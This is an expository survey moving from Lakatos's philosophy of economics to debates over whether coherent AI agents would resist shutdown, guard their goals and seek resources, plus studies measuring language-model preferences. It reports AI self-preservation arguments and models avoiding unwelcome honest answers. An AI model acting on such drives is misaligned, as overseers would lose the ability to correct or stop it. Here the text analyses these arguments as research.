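Lakatos wanted scientists to be patient with new programmes. He thought decades might pass before one produced its first novel fact, and he called early refutation "dangerous methodological cruelty". He also wanted patience with old programmes, since a degenerating one can recover. But he never said how long scientists should wait, and Mäki adds that he never said how serious a programme's failures may become in the meantime. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, scientists can always justify waiting a little longer.

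A programme's recovery is also hard to recognize when it begins. Lakatos thought that a "creative shift" in the positive heuristic could revive a programme. McGovern points out, and Lakatos accepted, that such a shift is ad hoc₃, one of the marks of degeneration, because it departs from the existing heuristic. An economist who sees a programme change its heuristic therefore can't tell whether it is recovering or degenerating until its later predictions succeed or fail.

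Lakatos's defence was that he only appraised how programmes stood and gave no advice. That position is consistent and fits the history of monopolistic competition, which looked barren in 1972 and useful after 1977. But it makes his method much less helpful to a student choosing a thesis topic or a committee awarding grants. Worrall offered them a little more guidance. When two programmes have equally good evidence, he preferred the one whose successes follow from its own heuristic, because that suggests it will have more successes.

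### An excuse for the dominant theory

In 1987 Philip Mirowski argued that Lakatosian methods mostly served to justify whatever theory was already dominant. Hands agrees that economists liked Lakatos partly because he asked less of them. Popper wanted scientists to be ready to give up almost any assumption, whereas Lakatos let them keep a hard core of assumptions and look for confirmations. Roger Backhouse, a historian of economics, suggests that economists found the method attractive because they already accepted its criterion of appraisal.

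Mäki describes an unintended bias in the same direction. A programme that few researchers study will produce few novel facts and look degenerating for that reason alone. Suppose a thousand economists work on the dominant programme and twenty on a rival. Over ten years, the dominant programme yields one confirmed novel prediction for every fifty researchers, and the rival yields one for every twenty. The dominant programme then has twenty predictions to the rival's one, although its researchers were less productive. Behavioural economics was in roughly the rival's position in 1972. Mäki proposes appraising both the theories and the institutions that decide who gets attention, money and posts.

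Latsis and Blaug both used Lakatos's method to criticize orthodox theories, which partly answers Mirowski. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* adds that Popper's rules, taken literally, would condemn every known economic theory, so they give no grounds for preferring one to another. Lakatos's comparison of programmes can at least favour one side. Economists turn the method into an excuse when they use only the part that protects their core assumptions and don't ask what the revised theory predicts.

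### Repairs and continued use

In 1992 Backhouse proposed repairing Lakatos's method by allowing a greater variety of research programmes while keeping its criterion of appraisal. This would help with problems with the hard core, since some programmes could have looser cores, but it would not satisfy Hands, who objects to the criterion. Salanti's wider notion of novelty does change the criterion. By 2012 Backhouse had moved further from Lakatos, and recommended studying what economists do while keeping some standards for criticizing it. He thought this would support Blaug's complaints about empty formal theory better than Lakatos's rules had.

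Others kept Lakatos's terms as a source of questions. Hausman (2023), in *The Structure and Strategy of Economics*, finds the concept of a research programme partly misleading and too sketchy to apply directly to economics. But in *An Introduction to Philosophy of Science* (2023), he credits Lakatos and Kuhn with useful categories and with seeing that scientists revise their theories in a structured way. For example, asking what the positive heuristic of mainstream economics is draws attention to how many of its models aim to show that an equilibrium will occur.

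Practising economists paid less attention to methodologists' rejection of Lakatos's criteria. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis found them still using Kuhn's or Lakatos's terms in the early 2000s, in fields from monetary to health economics, and suggested that this may be "mumpsimus", Joan Robinson's word for clinging to a familiar framework whatever its faults. Rosenberg had similarly joked in 1986 that the methodologists had attached themselves to a degenerating research programme. McGovern defends the methodologists, arguing that when the history of economics failed to fit Lakatos's scheme, they had to look at how economists really work, and learned a good deal.

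### Verdicts and evidence

Hands says that his criticisms do not make testing unimportant or the case histories worthless. They do undermine the step from a case history to the label "degenerating", because that step relies on a disputed boundary around the programme and a demand for novel facts that may be too strict, and it has no time limit. The observations that led to the label need separate assessment, so the table lists them apart from the label for four of the cases.

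| Case | Verdict that depends on Lakatos's criteria | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolistic competition | Latsis: the revision predicted no novel fact, so the programme was degenerating | The theory cannot predict how new firms will affect prices until someone measures demand |
| Consumer demand | Adding past prices until the equation passes the homogeneity test is ad hoc₁ | Researchers rejected homogeneity in several countries and kept the theory |
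| Preference reversals | Attempts to explain them away were ad hoc₂ | Reversals remained common when experimenters paid subjects and changed the procedure |
| Prospect theory | It is a progressive rival to expected utility | Its squared error on one set of gambles was 29% lower when fitted, and 9% lower with parameters fixed in advance |

The evidence can also be disputed. Hands notes that economists can nearly always say that what someone observed was "not really" involuntary unemployment or "not really" profit. In the 1991 volume, Kim argued that Lakatos's method does not solve the older problem of deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Hausman's weak-link principle gives some guidance. By that principle, the laboratory evidence on preference reversals is stronger than the rejections of homogeneity, which might still be due to bad equations.

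## Theorems about coherent agents as an argument about advanced AI

Economists could test expected utility theory on shoppers, traders and students. The best-known forecasts about advanced AI were made before anyone had such a system to observe, so they were based on theorems and money-pump arguments instead.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument an early form. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that AI systems would approximate rational economic behaviour, that almost all would protect their utility functions from modification, and that they would try to acquire resources. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, defended the part about coherence at greater length. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

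1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will, in some situations, give up things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not do this, or at least not in ways that people could notice.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximized expected utility.
4. An expected-utility maximizer can achieve almost any goal better if it has more resources, stays switched on and keeps its present goal.
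5. So a sufficiently capable AI will tend to acquire resources and to resist shutdown and changes to its goal.

Omohundro supported step 2 by contrasting machines with people. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on the irrational habits that competitors already exploit. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected that an AI able to redesign itself would look for every weakness it might have and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. People seldom meet the persistent traders, but if he is right, AI systems could become coherent without ever meeting them. His example for steps 4 and 5 was a chess-playing robot, which would resist shutdown only because it can't play chess when it is off.

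Yudkowsky supported step 1 with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one life instead of thirty. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as if he put one consistent price on a life, even if he never consciously sets one.

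Yudkowsky's example for the independence axiom is a version of the Allais choices. A player prefers a certain $1 million (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch is set to A. If a coin lands heads, she gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, and she pays another penny to move it back to A. She is two cents worse off than if she had left the switch alone.

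She could avoid the loss by looking ahead, as an agent with cyclic preferences sometimes can. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his demonstrations are not proofs and are more like intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that step 3 is too weak to support step 4. Suppose a robot makes three moves, each to the left or the right, so there are eight possible histories. It goes left, right, left. If we give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, the robot has maximized its utility. If it had gone left three times, we would have given the 1 to that history instead. We can do the same for a robot that twitches at random, so calling a robot an expected-utility maximizer does not help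 us predict its next move. In Lakatos's terms, a utility function written after the fact is ad hoc₁.

A shopper can fail the GARP test because economists assume beforehand that her utility depends only on what is in her basket. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, looked for a similar restriction on utility that would give the claim about AI some content. His example is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if its utility depends only on where it is, but not necessarily if its utility depends on its whole history, because it may value the round trip itself.

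No theorem determines which kind of utility function a capable agent will have. Ngo points out that many ordinary goals concern histories. Suppose someone wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false.

The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. An observer who calls the trip incoherent therefore assumes that these differences don't matter to the agent. This assumption about what the agent wants is usually sensible, but it doesn't come from the axioms. Ngo later doubted that his own definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad conclusion.

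Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, while a forecaster needs to know what is likely. We can always invent a utility function that makes an agent's behaviour optimal, but the agent may have other preferences that its behaviour serves badly. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the program prefers more money to less, it has a reason to change whatever produced these decisions. Its designers have a similar reason, and a competing program without the fault may replace it.

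Grace expects such repairs to be modest. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades. It would then pursue much the same goals with less waste, which would make it more goal-directed in the sense that worried Shah. Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that it has not made humans coherent in the Allais choices. The reply also requires the system to have preferences distinguishable from its behaviour, and Grace allows that the coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has none.

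Step 4 needs goals about outcomes as well. If a robot's utility function rewards only the exact twitches it is going to make, the robot gains nothing from money or a longer life. In 2021 Alexander Turner, Shah and colleagues proved theorems about what most goals have in common. For example, suppose a robot ends up in one state if someone switches it off, and can choose among three others if it stays on. If we draw a utility for each of the four states at random, then three times out of four the best state is one the robot can reach only by staying on. This supports Omohundro's claim about "almost any goal", but developers do not draw an AI's goals at random, so the figure is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

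### Incomplete preferences

Step 1 fails if an agent can violate one of the axioms without wasting anything. Completeness is the axiom most likely to allow this, and some economists had given it up long before the debate about AI. Robert Aumann questioned it in 1962, and in 1986 Truman Bewley used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose theory Hausman cited as a rival to expected utility, made a general case against the axiom in the 1980s. He thought that people often have to choose before they have resolved a conflict among their values, and that they need not pretend to have resolved it. In his view, they should consider every way of weighing their values that they have not ruled out, and choose an option that is best under at least one of those weightings.

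Levi used this rule to defend the choices Allais described. A player who has not settled how much more $5 million is worth to her than $1 million may find that A and B are each best on some weighing, and that C and D are too. Levi then lets her compare the worst outcomes. A guarantees $1 million and B does not, so she takes A. C and D can both leave her with nothing, so she is free to take D. Prospect theory describes the same choices but does not justify them.

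Levi's rule also shows what Robert's hospital looks like without a complete ranking. Suppose that Robert cannot settle how to weigh children against pensioners, and can fund only one of three projects. X saves ten children, Y saves ten pensioners, and Z saves four of each. If a child's life has weight w and a pensioner's 1 − w, the projects are worth

X = 10w, Y = 10(1 − w), Z = 4.

Whatever w is, either X or Y is worth at least 5, so the rule excludes Z. But if X were unavailable, Robert could choose Z over Y, because Z is worth more whenever w is above 0.6. An economist who had seen him choose only between pairs might therefore wrongly expect him to sometimes pick Z from all three.

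The example also shows why Yudkowsky's argument needs options that are small relative to the budget, a condition he acknowledges. He holds that if no consistent weights fit Robert's spending, Robert could rearrange it to save more people in one group without losing any in another. In the example, no weights make Z the best project, yet neither X nor Y saves more people in both groups. Robert can improve on Z only by tossing a coin between X and Y, which saves five people in each group on average.

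Hands listed completeness among the assumptions that economists could not refute in practice. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, offer a way to refute it. They give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that a consumer may be unable to compare two options, and show how to use an instrumental variable to reject the hypothesis that everybody's preferences are complete. Roughly, if something unrelated to people's tastes changes what they choose, their tastes must have left some choices open. The method works even with aggregate data, and they applied it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

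### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) brought completeness into the debate about AI. He distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. Someone else might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. She has a preferential gap between the two, so her preferences are incomplete. She can pick one if she has to, but this does not show that she ranks it at least as high as the other.

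Thornley then went through the results that writers on AI usually cite for step 1.

| Result | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences that satisfy all four axioms | We can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences that satisfy Savage's own axioms | The same, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences |
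| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | It avoids sure losses only if its beliefs obey the rules of probability |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | The beliefs behave like probabilities |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities |

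None of these results implies that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid wasting what it values. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness. Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooked completeness when he tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses, and that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume it.

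A critic replied to Thornley with a short theorem about an agent that can name, for any two states of the world, the sum it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can profit by trading such an agent through a series of states and back to the first, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic had already noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent can price every move. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had left an assumption unstated.

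### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

There is a money pump for completeness, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It needs only three options:

- A: the egg and a dollar
- A−: the egg alone
- B: the wedding album

The owner prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and both A and A−. She starts with A and knows that a trader will offer her B for it, and then A− for B. Her preferences permit both trades, and if she makes both, she loses a dollar. If she decides each time by tossing a coin, she makes both trades one time in four.

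But her preferences also permit her to refuse either trade, so they do not force her into the loss. Thornley proposes that she remove the risk by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will not accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

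Her choice now depends on her past, since someone with the same preferences who had always owned the album could trade it for the egg. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents both choices, although a function over whole histories could, as Shah's construction guarantees. Whether step 3 is true of her therefore depends on which kind of function it refers to, and only the one over goods would help predict her behaviour.

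Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into a general rule for choosing plans. The agent may follow any plan it finds acceptable, as long as no other such plan was strictly better when both were available. Petersen proved that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences need not be transitive, provided they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds under uncertainty for agents that reason backwards from their last choice. For agents that replan as they go, he has to assume that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

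Petersen also considers whether such an agent would end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls trammelling. He and Eric Chen compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but at the start it could have gone either way. Petersen proved that, for agents that do not know what choices lie ahead, none of the gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear, and some always remain. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this just moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The objection is fair for someone who meets the mule halfway to the hay, because she can treat it as an animal that prefers hay, but someone who has to forecast its behaviour in advance cannot treat it that way.

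### A contract between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them. They model it as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. In their example John and David share a pizza, and these are some of their utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

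John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, and their expected utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. As a committee, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their joint preferences over the three are complete.

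The contract sometimes needs a random element. Suppose John and David start with anchovy three times out of four and mushroom otherwise. If both give up their vetoes, David's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. But if David gives up his veto only one time in three, they have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni as often as they used to have mushroom. David's expected utility then rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent will keep making such improvements until it becomes a utility maximizer.

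They acknowledge several problems with this argument. John and David consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. They must also expect the same offers. Their committee refuses every swap between pizzas it cannot rank, while Petersen's agent need not refuse them all.

If John and David choose a whole plan in advance, they may not need a contract. In the first version of the example, refusing both swaps gives them an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, and accepting both gives them an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. A principle called Stochastic Dominance requires them to prefer accepting, because it replaces the chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits them to refuse, because whichever pizza they start with, they have no preference between keeping it and swapping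 it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend Stochastic Dominance in cases of this kind. Levi's rule also favours accepting, because it is better by David's utilities, by John's and by any mixture of the two.

An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore get the benefit of the contract without first deciding where anchovy ranks. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that refusing every unranked swap is wasteful, but they have not shown that completing the agent's preferences is the only remedy.

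### What training selects for

The theorems establish how an agent chooses if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. A conclusion about advanced AI also requires the empirical premise that training, or an AI's own revisions, will produce systems that care about outcomes in the world and have few gaps in their preferences over them. Completeness matters most for step 5, because an agent with a preferential gap between a short run and a longer one need not give up anything to prevent its own shutdown. Thornley has therefore proposed building AI systems with such gaps.

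In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the step from avoiding exploitation to expected utility. He concluded that the simple argument fails, but thought we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from how it fails. Omohundro's condition that repairs must not take too many resources already raises one difficulty. A system needs protection only from exploitation it is likely to face, and checking its preferences over every possible gamble takes time and computing power. If nobody will ever offer it the Allais switch, it loses nothing by leaving that inconsistency in place.

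Yudkowsky agrees that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He suggests that a powerful system's remaining failures of coherence may be too subtle for people to see, in which case we should still predict its behaviour as if it were coherent. This is a reasonable answer for errors of calculation, but it does not cover preferential gaps, which can be large and easy to see without leaving the agent worse off.

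Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, gives better support for step 2. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each leg of the journey. It scores 9 if it goes straight there and 6 if it first travels round three cities. Training will favour the direct route, even though some utility function over histories would make the round trip ideal. This answers Shah's objection for systems whose training rewards outcomes, but the answer comes from the scoring, not the theorems. Training also leaves open how the robot will choose between options that were never scored against each other.

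Language models learn much of their behaviour by imitation. In *Universal AI as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) analyses a learner that tries to do what the world would have produced in its place. He proves that it makes only finitely many large errors, in a suitable averaged sense, and that people can teach it to behave like any computable function. Maximizing a reward is one of the patterns it can learn, with no special status. If the people it imitates choose A and D in Allais's problem, a faithful imitator will too. The learner is a mathematical ideal, but the result makes it hard to argue that learning ability alone leads to coherence.

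In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which can carry out a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. Their theorem links capability to internal structure more strongly than anything in the money-pump literature. But it concerns what the agent has learned about the world, while the agent's users supply its goals.

Developers can even write a score that rewards gaps. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could choose between shorter and longer runs. A simplified version of their scoring shows how it works. An agent plays two rounds and cannot remember the first when it plays the second. In each round it earns 1 point for collecting all the coins available in a run of the length it chose, but only half a point if it repeats the length from the first round.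 If it chooses the long run with probability p, its expected total is

1 + 2p(1 − p) + ½[p² + (1 − p)²] = 1.5 + p(1 − p).

An agent that always chooses the long run expects 1.5 points, and one that chooses at random expects 1.75, which is the maximum. Adding coins to the long run does not change this, because points depend on the share of available coins the agent collects. The agent's choice between lengths is therefore insensitive to sweetening, which is Thornley's test for a preferential gap. In the experiments, the agents learned to choose between lengths nearly at random and still collected coins effectively within each run. They were small networks in very simple worlds, so it is not yet known whether a more capable system would keep such gaps through the rest of its training.

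## Measured coherence in AI models

Researchers have tested the coherence of many systems more capable than those small networks. Most of the tests use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The methods come largely from economics. A researcher repeatedly presents a model with options and checks whether its answers are consistent. A model's "preference" here means only a stable pattern in its answers.

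### Budgets and portfolios

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported the first well-known test in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, published in *PNAS*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at stated prices. Each round had 25 decisions, and they ran 100 rounds in each of four settings: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They checked every round against GARP, the consistency test for purchases, and scored it on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means no violations. They also recruited 347 Americans for comparison.

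| Setting | People, standard version | GPT, standard version | GPT, prices worded differently | GPT, choice among 11 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Random choices would rarely pass the standard test, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But GPT's scores fell sharply, and more than people's did, when the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", although the budgets were the same.

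GPT may have scored highly because it divided its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues estimated for it were almost the same in all four settings, close to √a + √b for amounts a and b of the two goods. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, someone with this utility function spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes, the same 3:1 ratio as the numbers in the prompt. A program that always divided its points this way would pass GARP every time without weighing meat against tomatoes.

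*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets. It also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Chen and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the decision-maker's age, sex or education. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

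Newer models have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (June 2026), Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, pairs of portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. All twelve got perfect scores for preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. On transitivity, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the others scored between 0.957 and 1.

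The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. A chooser with no reason to prefer either label should pick each about half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means equal treatment. This bias does no harm when the options are the same. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, which matters mainly when two options are nearly equal.

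### Utility Engineering

Budgets and portfolios cover a narrow range of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between possible events, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two events at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model preferred one event to the other.

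They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each event x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of each model's answers and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger, more capable models, which also had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each preference.

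Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. This is better evidence for expected utility than the lack of preference cycles is. The fitted utilities get their scale from how reliably a model prefers one event to another, so the method doesn't guarantee that a lottery's utility will match that average.

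Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

The content of the rankings also attracted attention. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

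### Order, wording and forced choices

Asking about each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either event, but it also hides the bias. A model that always answers "A" will seem indifferent between all 500 events, even though its answers don't depend on the events at all. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities depended on presentation and found that, in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels and phrasings, and prompts with typing errors. This shows that the average ranking is robust to these changes, but a user who asks once may still get an answer that depends on the order of the options.

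It is hard to tell from forced choices whether a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that may only reply "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. Even if it picks each event half the time, researchers would still need Thornley's sweetening test to tell a gap from indifference. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score measures how reliably a model answers with one of the permitted labels, so Llama 3.1 70B's low score of 0.758 is not evidence for or against gaps in its preferences.

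*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a more suitable format for moral dilemmas by letting a model answer "Equal" or "Depends". The study excludes these answers from its ranking of the model's values and reports their frequency separately. "Depends" is still ambiguous, since it may mean only that the dilemma lacks an important detail.

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) which of two jokes is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, and all items are equally subject to noise, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time.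 The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

They explain this as the model switching between several rankings, each consistent in itself. When they fitted a mixture of rankings, one ranking received nearly all the weight in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other combinations needed the equivalent of 1.1 to 4.9 rankings. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

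This does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' fitted model, because that model allows more noise for some events than for others. Suppose an AI model almost always picks a bicycle over a kayak but answers erratically about horses. It might pick the bicycle over a horse 70% of the time and the kayak over a horse 60% of the time. That breaks the rule, although a single ranking (bicycle, kayak, horse) explains all the answers. But Chawla and colleagues also found strong cycles, which unequal noise can't explain. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The models were also inconsistent about city populations, where there is a correct answer, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from poor knowledge rather than conflicting values.

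A model may also have different preferences when it plays different characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two open-weight models, a direction in the model's internal activity predicts which tasks it will choose. Pushing the activity further in that direction while the model played an evil character made the model more evil. The direction therefore seems to track what suits the current character, so a preference ranking measured in a chatbot's usual role may not hold in another.

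### Gambles and diagnoses

Models that reason before answering choose between gambles more like an expected-payoff maximizer than conversational models do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this agent was between 0.86 and 1 for leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for leading conversational models. For people it was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility.

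The order of the gambles and the wording of gains and losses had little effect on the reasoning models' choices but a large effect on those of the conversational models. This matters more than the low correlations, because a coherent agent may turn down the higher expected payoff if it dislikes risk, but its choice should not depend on the order of the options. An agent that maximizes expected payoff satisfies all four axioms, so the reasoning models' choices are evidence of coherence, including independence, for these gambles.

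Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight model suggest that mathematical training accounts for much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. The reasoning models may simply treat a gamble as an arithmetic problem, in which case their choices would not show how they rank things that have no price. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, all the models' choices moved away from those of the expected-payoff agent, and the conversational models' choices moved much further.

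Other tests of risky choice found more caution. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk, and the strongest aversion was nearly four times the weakest. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that nine models mostly followed expected value, but when a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, eight of the nine took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. Versions of prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of the nine models. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59. Since prospect theory can also fit much made-up behaviour, its good fit is limited evidence that the models weigh probabilities as people do.

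Medical decisions let researchers check whether a model's choices agree with its beliefs. Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease four times as bad as a false alarm. She should diagnose the disease whenever its probability p is above 20%, because that is when 4p > 1 − p. If she calls one patient healthy at a 30% probability of disease and another ill at 15%, no weighting of the two errors explains both decisions.

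Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this reasoning to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four areas of diagnosis. They asked each model for a probability and, separately, a decision, with the option to defer, then estimated the costs that best explained its decisions. The models were substantially but imperfectly consistent, and they were poor at describing the costs their decisions implied and at adopting different costs when prompted to. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also predicts decisions from stated probabilities, and finds that more capable models behave more consistently across different subjects and ways of asking.

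### Choices with consequences

In the experiments so far, the model's answer had no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models from ten companies do the tasks they chose. A model might choose between converting 40 temperatures to Celsius and converting 80, between two questions that people had posted online, or between two pieces of professional work.

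The models had clear preferences, some of which are hard to trace to training. More capable models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when they choose their own subject, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

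Wang and colleagues also confirmed part of Mazeika and colleagues' result. For the online questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). After they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the same exclusion weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, arguing that choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but with the biased models included, part of the improvement may reflect a weaker habit of answering "A" rather than a clearer ranking of tasks.

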